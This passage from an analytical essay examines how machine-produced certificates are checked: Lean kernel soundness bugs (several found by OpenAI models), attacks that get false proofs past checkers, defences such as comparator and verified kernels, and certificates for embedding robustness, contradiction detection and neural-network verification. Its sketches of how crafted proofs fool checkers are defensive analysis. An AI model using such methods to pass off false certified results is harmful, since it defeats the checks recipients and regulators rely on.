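Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as further evidence against storing proofs for other programs to check. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. De Moura draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed a bug in each of two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. I think de Moura is right that needing two bugs makes a false proof harder to get accepted, but an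 AI model that can find one of them may well be able to find the other.

### More kernel faults in August

The next round of bugs came after Paulson wrote and is a better test of his doubts. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made twelve changes to the kernel. The release notes classify five of them as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five problems affected users of comparator. Later that month, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models.

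One involved the kernel's stored results from earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to calculate whether two expressions are equal. Its test is cautious and sometimes misses a true equality, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups, and it then treated A and C as equal because they were in the same group. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this inconsistency, and according to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1, nanoda catches both.

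Another fault was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not simplify the expression's type far enough to tell, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression as malformed. This disabled a safeguard that stops proofs from improperly extracting data. Nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited this fault.

The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs, rather than in the kernel's logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory so that it can delete unused objects. A proof could push this 32-bit count past its maximum, so that it wrapped around and Lean deleted an object still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

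A second kernel would therefore have stopped two of these three attacks. This counts against Paulson's scepticism, although according to the release notes the bugs were found by OpenAI's models, not through a disagreement between kernels.

All three attacks need a specially constructed input. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, they therefore matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people checking their own ordinary code. That is reassuring for most mathematicians, but a certificate that a company sends to a customer or regulator does come from an untrusted source.

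### Were published machine-learning certificates affected?

Some published machine-learning certificates use release candidates of Lean 4.30, which are test versions issued shortly before the final release. These versions had the Collatz bug. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

They almost certainly had the comparison bug as well. Lean's developers run a public site, the Kernel Arena, that runs many checkers on the same proofs. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* on that site records that the official kernel accepted the false proof at versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0, which come before and after 4.30.

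These bugs don't make the certificates false. A proof that a weighted average lies between 0 and 100 doesn't need strange nested types or overflowing counters, so its author is unlikely to trigger the bugs by accident. But a recipient who doesn't trust the supplier should not rely on a 4.30 kernel. They should be able to recheck the same proof with a newer kernel, since current kernels in the arena can read proofs exported from Lean 4.29.1.

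### Replay, comparison and independent kernels

The simplest defence is replay, in which `lean4checker` loads the compiled file and sends its contents through the kernel again. This catches declarations that got into the file without a proper check. Lean's reference manual recommends using it routinely to protect against bugs and deter simple attacks. But replay uses the same kernel, with the same faults, and it does not check whether the theorem is the one the recipient wanted.

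It also assumes that the compiled file contains well-formed data. In January 2026 Hanson forced the number −4,294,967,296 into a place where Lean stores natural numbers, which cannot be negative. The kernel's fast arithmetic then evaluated the number as neither greater than a certain large number nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom audit listed only `propext`. Both `lean4checker` and SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a proof with a trusted statement, accepted the proof. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within hours.

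Comparator rejected Hanson's proof because it exports the proof as text and reads it back. The malformed number became an ordinary 4,294,967,296, and the proof no longer worked. Henrik Böving said in the same thread that comparator treats both the source and the compiled file as potentially malicious. It also runs untrusted code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.

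Comparator is also meant to stop redefinition attacks. The recipient writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the supplier provides a "solution" file. Comparator checks that the two theorems match and that the solution uses only permitted axioms. In Rute's example, the challenge would use ordinary addition and the solution would use multiplication, so the theorems would not match. For a patent certificate, the recipient would need a trusted copy of the definitions of effective score and claim coverage, because a challenge that takes its definitions from the supplier offers little protection.

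Lean's manual calls comparator the "gold standard", but comparator cannot detect a kernel bug that survives the export to text, as the Collatz bug did. It also cannot detect a mistake in the challenge. For example, in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got six kernels to accept a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture.

Independent kernels reduce the risk from kernel bugs. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` checks a proof with all of them and the official kernel. They are not equally independent. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean, for example, is written in Lean but closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, and it had the same Collatz bug. Lean's page on Lean4Lean calls it "not really an independent implementation".

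Lean's *Checker "official"* shows that the official kernel at version 4.35.0 rejects all 97 invalid test proofs in the Kernel Arena and accepts all 150 valid ones. Lean4Lean also rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but it wrongly rejects seven valid ones. These are good results, but many of the tests come from bugs the developers already knew about, so they can't show how many bugs remain.

The defences also help only when people use them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, argues that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before readers can rely on it. A month after the release, nobody had carried out those tests systematically.

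### Is the kernel small, and is it verified?

People who argue for trusting Lean often claim that its kernel has only about 5,000 lines of code and has been verified in Lean itself.

The first is roughly right, but it leaves out a lot of code that also has to work. The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with very large numbers, and Lean's developers now require a newer version because bugs in older ones could produce wrong results. The compiler that turns the kernel's source code into a working program also has to work correctly.

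Even 5,000 lines can contain complicated rules. Paulson objects that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In Isabelle, code outside the kernel builds complex types out of simpler ones, so a mistake in that code should make a construction fail rather than create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles nested types directly, and the Collatz bug was in the code that does this.

The claim about verification was false when the Collatz bug appeared. Carneiro was working on a proof that Lean4Lean correctly implements Lean's logic, but his proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, which include nested types. De Moura writes that trying to finish this part would have exposed the bug.

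By October 2026 the claim was true of a different kernel, con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` as long as the set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

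The official C++ kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, is still unverified. A bug in the kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if this particular proof triggered it. De Moura thinks trouble is more likely to come from Lean's compiler or runtime, on which con-leche still depends. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. If a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime let a false proof through, Rust's would be very unlikely to have the same fault.

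## Can a certificate show that a judgement survives rewording or contrary evidence?

Even a perfect kernel would accept a patent certificate built on a score that changes when someone rewords the claim. The patent certificates also use only the passage that best matches each element, so a sentence elsewhere in the datasheet that rules the element out doesn't affect the result. In a follow-up paper of May 2026, Koomullil presents a certificate for each problem and tests both.

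### How far a rewording can move a score

An encoder is a network that turns a text into an embedding, which is a vector. Most encoders scale their embeddings to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two texts is the inner product of their embeddings, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

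Let q be the embedding of a query, q′ the embedding of a reworded query, and d the embedding of a document. The drift r is the distance between q and q′. Rewording changes the similarity to the document by

q·d − q′·d = (q − q′)·d.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since d has length 1,

|q·d − q′·d| ≤ |q − q′| × |d| = r.

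So if a rewording drifts by at most r, the similarity changes by at most r. If a query scores 0.84 and its rewordings drift by at most 0.10, each of them scores at least 0.74 and stays above a threshold of 0.65. With a drift of 0.35, the bound guarantees only 0.49, so a rewording might fall below the threshold. The largest drift for which the bound keeps every rewording at or above the threshold is 0.19.

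A drift of 0.19 is small. For vectors of length 1, r² = 2 − 2c, where r is the distance between the two wordings and c is their similarity, so this drift corresponds to a similarity of about 0.98. Two wordings with a similarity of 0.94 are already 0.35 apart. Working with angles gives slightly stronger guarantees, 0.78 instead of 0.74 in the first case and 0.60 instead of 0.49 in the second. Koomullil's certificate can't use this improvement as it stands, because it requires only that the query embeddings have length at most 1.

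### Only the listed rewordings count

The certificate contains a finite list of rewordings, their embeddings, and a proof that none of them drifts further than the stated r. It proves nothing about rewordings not on the list. A supplier could list only versions with extra spaces or different capital letters and get a very small drift. Adding rewordings can raise the maximum drift but never lower it, so a suspicious recipient can extend the list and check whether the guarantee still holds. The claim that the listed texts keep the meaning is an oracle assumption.

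The bound is useful because it holds for all documents at once, including any added to the collection later. For one known document, we don't need it, because we can easily score every listed rewording against that document directly. The bound also holds for every embedding within distance r of the original, but we can't determine from the certificate which unlisted texts have such embeddings, because that would require a proof about the encoder.

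The compiled version has a more basic problem. Its proof assumes two standard facts about vectors as axioms. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The other is the rule used in the derivation above,

(u − v)·w = u·w − v·w.

This is true when u, v and w have the same number of entries. But in Koomullil's code an embedding is a list of any length, and the Lean function he uses to subtract two lists stops at the end of the shorter one. If u is the empty list, u − v is also empty, and the rule becomes u·w = u·w − v·w. So v·w must be 0 for every v and w. But the one-entry list containing 1 has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the axiom leads to a contradiction and can be used to prove anything.

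The mathematics behind the bound is still right, and the fault is easy to repair. If the definition fixed the number of entries, Lean could prove the rule instead of assuming it as an axiom. Until someone makes that change, the kernel's acceptance of this theorem guarantees nothing. The axiom audit lists the rule by name, but an auditor who accepted it as textbook algebra would have missed the fault.

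### Does the encoder notice changes of meaning?

An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would have zero drift and would be useless. Koomullil therefore adds a second list, of edits that change the meaning, such as inserting "not" or replacing one company's name with another's. The encoder passes his test on a query if every edit on this list moves the embedding further than any harmless rewording does. In his notation,

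Δ² = (smallest drift of a meaning-changing edit)² − (largest drift of a harmless rewording)²,

and the encoder passes if Δ² is positive. The bound on similarity does not depend on this test. A query can fail it and still have a perfectly valid limit on how much its listed rewordings change its score.

Koomullil tried the test on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one passage. He had GPT-5 write 25 harmless rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 questions. Three language models checked the labels and were unanimous on 95% of them. He computed the drifts with two encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and an open model, all-mpnet-base-v2. Before the run, he had set pass marks of 80% of questions for the OpenAI encoder and 60% for the open one.

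They reached 29.7% and 19.6%. The questions were only 10 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Negating such a question changes one or two tokens, while a harmless paraphrase may reorder the whole sentence. Koomullil thinks that encoders represent short texts mainly by their surface form, so the paraphrase's representation ends up further from the original's than the negation's does.

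After seeing the overall failure, he also broke the results down by type of edit. With the OpenAI encoder, the test held for 96.7% of questions when the harmless edits were limited to minor changes such as punctuation and the meaning-changing edits were limited to swapped names. It held for 45.0% when he compared full paraphrases with changes to a single attribute, such as a date or a number. Some of the improvement over 29.7% is automatic, because the test compares the worst cases on two lists and shorter lists have milder worst cases. The low figure for attributes is still a problem for patent work, where a claim may depend on whether a ratio is 2:1 and many claim elements are no longer than these questions.

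The results for long texts were very different. Koomullil repeated the experiment with 64 paragraphs from the same dataset, typically about 110 tokens long. The test held for all 64 with the OpenAI encoder and for 63 with the open one. Even with so few paragraphs, the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals are 94% and 92%.

But the effect is surprisingly large. The median Δ² for the OpenAI encoder was 0.39, so in a typical paragraph every meaning-changing edit had a squared drift of at least 0.39, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.80 or less. I would expect changing one date in a 110-token paragraph to cause much less drift. Perhaps GPT-5 shortened the paragraphs or changed much more than it needed to. I would want to read some of the edited paragraphs before relying on the result.

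The test is also a poor guide to whether search results are stable, since an encoder can pass on every paragraph while most rewordings still change what the system retrieves. Koomullil checked how often a harmless rewording changed the set of ten passages that best matched a text. With the OpenAI encoder, this happened for 81% of rewordings of short questions and 63% of rewordings of long paragraphs, though for the paragraphs about eight of the ten passages stayed the same on average. He had hoped the drift bound would predict which rewordings changed the set, but its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for perfect prediction, was between 0.13 and 0.15 in all four combinations of encoder and text length.

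### Combining several stages

A similarity score is usually one step in a longer process, and a small change at the start may grow through later steps. Koomullil describes each stage by two numbers. The margin m is how far the stage's input can move before its decision might change. The gain g is the largest factor by which the stage can multiply a change smaller than that margin.

Suppose the first stage has a margin of 0.10 and a gain of 3, and the second has a margin of 0.12. A change of size e at the start must be smaller than 0.10 to leave the first stage's decision unchanged. It can reach the second stage as a change of up to 3e, which must be smaller than 0.12, so the budget for the two stages together is 0.04. A change of 0.05 is within the margin of either stage on its own, but it could grow to 0.15 by the second stage and change the decision there.

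For any number of stages, the budget is the smallest of

m₁, m₂ / g₁, m₃ / (g₁ × g₂), and so on.

Lean has checked the rule for two stages. Koomullil argues for the general rule on paper by applying the two-stage rule repeatedly, and this argument looks straightforward to formalise.

A stage that makes a yes-or-no decision has a gain of 0, because it passes no change to later stages when its decision stays the same. Those later stages then don't limit the budget. In one of Koomullil's examples, which has seven stages, the second stage has a gain of 0 and the whole budget of 0.12 comes from the embedding stage at the start.

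The rule for combining stages is sound, but there is a mistake in how he gets that 0.12. He sets the margin of the embedding stage equal to the largest drift observed among the listed rewordings, when it should be the distance the embedding can move safely. With his choice, an encoder whose embeddings shift more under rewording gets a larger budget and looks more stable. The query that scored 0.84 against a threshold of 0.65 has a margin of 0.19 whatever the drift, and the drift should be checked against that margin.

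Another kind of rule suits stages that involve chance. *GenOS* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, proposes certificates for replacing one part of a system, such as a prompt or a model. Each certificate gives a limit on how much the replacement can change the probability of any outcome that matters at that point, and has a small chance of being wrong. When two certificates can be combined, their limits add, and so do their chances of error. If the limits are 2 and 3 percentage points, and each certificate has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the combined limit is 5 points with at most a 2% chance of error. Adding is crude, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent.

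### Evidence for and against

For contrary evidence, Koomullil starts from an answer that a language model has written using a set of retrieved passages. Another model splits the answer into small claims and gives each a weight. A third compares every claim with every passage and returns three numbers that add up to 1, for how far the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The system keeps the highest support and the highest contradiction that each claim gets from any passage. Comparing these two numbers with two thresholds gives the claim one of four statuses:

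| | Contradiction below its threshold | Contradiction at or above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Support at or above its threshold** | Supported | Contested |
| **Support below its threshold** | Unknown | Contradicted |

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with these four values in the 1970s, for reasoning from sources that may conflict. A single score can't make the same distinctions. Claims that the passages never mention and claims they contradict both get a low score, and a contested claim gets a high one if the score measures only support.

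Koomullil illustrates the method with an invented medical answer that contains five claims. The support threshold is 0.70 and the contradiction threshold is 0.50.

| Claim | Weight | Best support | Best contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| Dose frequency | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
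| Allergy check finds no problem | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

The system releases an answer only if enough of its weight is supported and little enough is contradicted or contested. Here, 6.0 of the total weight of 8.0 is supported (75%) and 1.5 is contradicted (about 19%). If the rule allows at most 5% for contradicted and contested claims together, it blocks the answer. A rule that required only 70% support would have released the answer, including its claim about the allergy.

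Lean proves that the system followed this rule. The certificate includes proofs that each status matches the scores and that the totals match the statuses, so a supplier can't just enter 0% for contradicted claims. The certificate must also show that the claims recombine into the original answer, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavourable claim. All of this depends on oracle assumptions about the models that split the answer and judge the passages.

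Even if the models judge correctly, a limit of 5% lets some contradictions through. In an answer with 30 claims of equal weight, one contradicted claim makes up only 3.3% of the total, which is too little to block the answer. The certificate records the contradiction, but a reader who sees only the answer won't know about it. Setting the limit to zero would prevent this, but it would also block a long answer over one minor error.

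### Keeping the part that passes

Blocking a whole answer because of one bad claim wastes the rest. Koomullil therefore defines the "maximal certifiable residue" as the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies every rule set by the system's operator. The system releases those claims and logs the ones it dropped.

In the medical example, one rule removes the allergy claim and the follow-up schedule because neither is supported. Another rule forbids recommending the drug unless the allergy claim is supported, so the drug recommendation is removed too. The diagnosis and the dose frequency remain, with a total weight of 4.0 out of 8.0.

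This is a strange answer to give a doctor, since it includes how often to take a drug but no longer includes which drug. A rule that keeps the frequency only if the drug is also there would fix this, but it can't be used with the certificate. The certificate requires a proof that removing claims from an acceptable answer always leaves an acceptable answer, and this rule accepts the drug and frequency together but rejects the frequency alone. Treating "this drug, twice a day" as a single claim could avoid the problem.

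The difficulty is more general, because sentences in an ordinary answer often qualify one another. If an answer recommends a drug but makes an exception for people with weak kidneys, the exception may be the claim that lacks support. Dropping it leaves a certified recommendation that is more dangerous than the original. The language model also has to split the answer into claims that can safely stand alone, and Lean cannot check whether it has done so correctly.

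Finding the best set can also be slow. Five claims have only 32 possible subsets, but 20 have more than a million, and Koomullil envisions answers with up to 100 claims. When each rule concerns one claim at a time, the system can drop the claims that fail. When rules concern pairs, such as a ban on releasing two claims that contradict each other, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Koomullil leaves the search to ordinary software outside Lean, but the certificate still has to prove that no acceptable subset weighs more. For 100 claims, the kernel could not do this by checking every subset.

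### The test on injected contradictions

Koomullil also tested the blocking rule on HotpotQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers of one to three sentences, using the passages the dataset marks as relevant. In 300 cases, software then altered one claim by negating it, swapping a name or changing a detail. Koomullil kept the 264 cases in which at least two of three models classified the altered claim as contradicted by the passages. For comparison, he used 203 unaltered answers, after removing 22 in which Claude declined to answer.

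| Method | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way status, at least 50% of weight supported | 100% | 6.4% |
| Four-way status, at least 90% of weight supported | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction score alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Cosine similarity, cut-off 0.90 | 100% | 26.6% |

In the headline comparison, the certified method blocked 13 of 203 unaltered answers (6.4%), while the cosine method blocked 54 (26.6%). The cosine method blocks an answer when no passage is similar enough to it. It is easy to beat because inserting "not" barely changes an embedding, as the rewording experiment showed. A better comparison is with the contradiction score alone, which also uses GPT-5 as the judge but drops the requirement for support. It missed about 6 of the 264 altered answers and blocked about 4 fewer unaltered ones than the certified method. Most of the success therefore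 comes from GPT-5's ability to spot contradictions, and little from the structure that Lean certifies.

The 6.4% figure is also the best of several. Koomullil tried eleven settings for the share of an answer that must be supported, from 50% to 100%, and the figure comes from the most lenient, 50%. At 90%, which he describes in his main results as the registered setting, the advantage over cosine similarity nearly disappears.

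The sample is large enough to support the basic result. With no misses in 264 cases, the true miss rate for contradictions of this kind is probably below 1.4%, and the 95% confidence interval for the false-block rate runs from 3.4% to 9.9%. I am more worried about how Koomullil made the contradictions. According to his published settings, GPT-5 wrote the alterations, was part of the panel that decided which to keep, and then acted as the detector. The 36 cases that the panel rejected may include subtle contradictions that GPT-5 would have missed. The answers were also so short that a single bad claim almost always exceeded the 5% limit. An injected error is probably easier to spot than a model's own error, which tends to fit the rest of the answer.

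Koomullil revised the protocol twice. He had predicted that the cosine method would catch at most 30% of the contradictions, but it could catch all of them. He then predicted instead that it could not catch them all while blocking 10% or fewer of the good answers. He also rewrote two more of the six predictions after finding them unworkable. In his own summary, the method failed most of its registered predictions in the first version and passed all of them in the last. He reports these changes openly, and some fixed real errors, such as counting refusals as good answers. But he rewrote predictions after seeing results from the same benchmark, so passing them is weak evidence, and nobody has yet repeated the test on fresh data.

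At first GPT-5 compared each claim with one passage at a time. Many HotpotQA answers combine facts from two passages, so neither passage alone supports them, and this version blocked 35.0% of the good answers even at the lenient setting. Joining all the passages into one text cut that to 6.4%. He does not mention that this change also left almost no way for a claim to be contested. Each claim now got only one set of three numbers, in which support and contradiction add up to at most 1. Both thresholds were 0.5, so a claim could be contested only if support and contradiction were both exactly 0.5. The experiment therefore hardly tested the contested status, which is the main reason for having four values instead of three. A fair test would need passages that disagree with one another.

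### Making the reasoning itself checkable

All these certificates rely on a number from a model for the crucial judgement of whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. Someone who doubts the number has nothing to examine. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to make this judgement possible to examine without turning it into formal logic.

Their system first has a language model solve a problem in ordinary prose. A second model rewrites the solution as a series of states, each a short list of what has been established and what remains to be found. Each step from one state to the next has one justification, which is a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. Other language models then check each step separately to see whether the justification accounts for everything that changed, which is a stricter test than whether the new state is true.

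The step from xy = 3y to x = 3 is valid only if y is not zero, a condition that is easy to miss in prose. Under the rule that every change needs a justification, the record must include "y is not zero" as a separate entry, and a judge can ask where it came from. Under the same rule, going from "eight DRAM chips soldered to the module" in a datasheet to "memory devices mounted on a circuit board" would need one entry stating that DRAM chips are memory devices and another stating that the module is a circuit board. A lawyer could dispute either entry, but a score of 0.87 contains no premises to dispute.

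The system certifies an answer if every step passes. Otherwise it declines, sometimes after trying to repair the solution. Saldivar and Slivinski ran it on 185 difficult problems from a corrected version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all the problems, so certification selects for better answers. But a much simpler method works equally well. They asked a single model how confident it was in each answer and took the 105 answers with the highest ratings. Of these, 97 were right with one model and 98 with another.

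They argue that most of the nine mismatches come from faults or ambiguities in the answer key, and report that every certified answer was at least defensible. Their follow-up doesn't quite support this. A panel of four AI judges clearly sided with the key in one case and with the system in two, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

The better evidence for the method comes from planted errors. The researchers generated 95 faulty proofs with one error each and gave them to GPT-5.5, either as a series of steps to judge separately or as a whole:

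| Planted error | Number | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The whole difference comes from hidden premises and invented citations. The researchers had predicted this, because a reader can see a wrong sum in any format but can see an unstated assumption only when something requires it to be written down. However, the errors were machine-generated, and nobody optimised them to fool these judges.

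Hidden premises matter a great deal in the lawyer's case, because whether a product infringes often depends on an unstated reading of a term. But this kind of record is weaker than a Lean certificate because its checkers are language models, which may share blind spots and may give a different verdict on a second run. If the first state wrongly records "at most" as "at least", every later step can be correct and the answer still wrong. A judge compares the first state with the problem to catch such errors, but Saldivar and Slivinski accept that subtle ones will get through, as they do when someone translates a problem into Lean.

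The two approaches could be combined, with Lean checking the computations and models or people judging the citations. A record of small, justified steps is easier to formalise than free prose. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest this combination but have not built it, so even the arithmetic in their certificates still depends on a language model.

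## Can the model that produces the score be verified?

The patent and pipeline certificates take every score as given. A neural-network verifier examines the model that produces the score. It treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and tries to prove something about its output for every input in a region, including untested inputs. This works for small networks, and some verifiers can produce certificates for their answers. The encoders that compare patent claims with datasheets are still too large to verify this way.

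### What can be stated about a network

The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number. A common property is that the output stays within a range, for example that the score never exceeds 0.31 inside the box. Another is monotonicity, which means that raising a particular input number never lowers the output. A third is robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the predicted class, or don't move the score by more than a stated amount.

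The latest report on the field's annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark of networks that estimate from sensor readings how much longer an aircraft component will last. Verifiers have to prove that the estimate stays within an expected range, that it responds monotonically when readings shift by 5% to 20%, and that it stays stable when up to 16 inputs change by up to 40%.

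These properties all relate input numbers to output numbers, so they can't express the claim that a score is correct, which relates an output to the world. Stating that claim formally would require a formula for which passages really disclose memory devices on a circuit board, and anyone who had that formula could use it instead of the network. A robustness proof doesn't show that the score is correct either, since even a network that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly stable. The proof starts from one input whose right answer a person has supplied, and if that person was wrong, it shows that the network gives the wrong answer throughout the region.

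Text adds a further difficulty, because a verifier needs a region of numbers and a sentence doesn't define one. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which concerns questions to chatbots, handles this by generating rewordings of a sentence, computing their embeddings, and taking the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must then show that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. That covers infinitely many points, far more than a declared list of rewordings. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger encoder that produced the embeddings.

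### Splitting a network into linear cases

Many networks alternate two kinds of step. A linear step multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

If a network had only linear steps, a verifier could answer questions about its range with linear programming, which is fast. A ReLU is not linear, but it has two linear pieces. The unit outputs 0 when its input z is at most 0 (inactive) and outputs z when z is at least 0 (active). The verifier can split the problem into these two cases and treat the unit as linear in each.

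To prove a property, the verifier searches for an input that breaks it. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If there is none, the verifier has to show that every case is impossible, and a certificate helps with this.

For example, suppose a network with one ReLU has the score f = ReLU(z), where z = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.1. To prove that the score cannot reach 0.31, we first assume that f ≥ 0.31.

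In the inactive case, f is 0, so −f ≥ 0. Adding this to f − 0.31 ≥ 0, with both multipliers equal to 1, gives −0.31 ≥ 0, which is false.

In the active case f equals z, and the certificate gives a multiplier for each constraint:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.4 − x₁ ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| f − 0.31 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ − z = 0 | 1 |
| z − f = 0 | 1 |

Adding these up cancels all the variables and leaves −0.01 ≥ 0, which is also false. Both cases are impossible, so the score stays below 0.31.

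The multipliers are not always 1. For a score of ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), the limits on x₁ and x₂ would need multipliers of 2 and 3 to make the variables cancel. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Multipliers for equations can be any numbers, but those for inequalities cannot be negative. No multipliers could have proved that the original score cannot reach 0.30, because x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1 give that score.

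A checker needs only the easy half of the lemma, that a solution and such a set of multipliers cannot both exist. Similarly, someone can check a greatest common divisor without Euclid's algorithm.

The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs, or more than 10⁴¹ for 137 units. Verifiers avoid most of the splits by showing that many units stay active, or stay inactive, throughout the region. The remaining splits form a tree, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one impossible case. But the general problem is NP-complete, so some trees will be enormous.

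### Marabou's certificates, from C++ to Imandra

Marabou, an established verifier, combines linear programming with case splitting. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified it to record a tree of this kind. In their trees, each leaf stores multipliers only for the equations. For the active case above, a leaf would contain just (1, 1). The checker adds the two equations to get x₁ − x₂ − f = 0 and calculates that the left side is at most 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.31 = −0.01, so it cannot be 0.

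They tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of 180 queries, and the certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou's arithmetic. A more precise solver, cvc5, then showed in under 20 seconds per query that the cases at all 77 leaves were impossible, so Marabou's answers to those 16 queries were still correct. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

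Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the certificates did not cover that stage and a mistake there would go unnoticed. The checker was also a C++ program with no proof that it worked correctly.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker and proved it sound, using Imandra as both the programming language and the theorem prover. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof first applies the easy half of Farkas' lemma to a single leaf, then shows that every split is covering, meaning that any solution to the original problem must satisfy at least one of the two new cases. Induction extends the result to the whole tree. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect its result.

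They compared it with the C++ checker on two sets of queries, and both checkers accepted every proof. The times are averages per query:

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Desmartin and colleagues report that the Imandra checker has a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times relative to Marabou's solving time, but it is about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second. They blame the exact arithmetic and the use of simple lists instead of faster data structures. They also left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more. Half a minute is reasonable for a certificate that a regulator checks once, but these networks are tiny.

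Smaller proofs would help. Marabou records many intermediate results, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports methods for shrinking the proofs. The best method cuts their size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Another approach is to prove the verifier's own code correct, so that no run needs a certificate. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk, using the verification language Dafny. Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to do the same for a whole verifier as large as Marabou.

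### Interval and CROWN bounds

Many verifiers try to avoid splitting by calculating bounds first. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. In the example above, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the score is at most 0.3, which proves the claim without considering two cases.

Intervals do badly when the same input affects the output in more than one way. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is

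y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x.

The true range of y is 0 to 0.5. Interval propagation bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and 0.5x between −0.5 and 0.5, then combines the extremes to get a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for y. This range is correct but loose, because ReLU(x) can't be 1 when 0.5x is −0.5.

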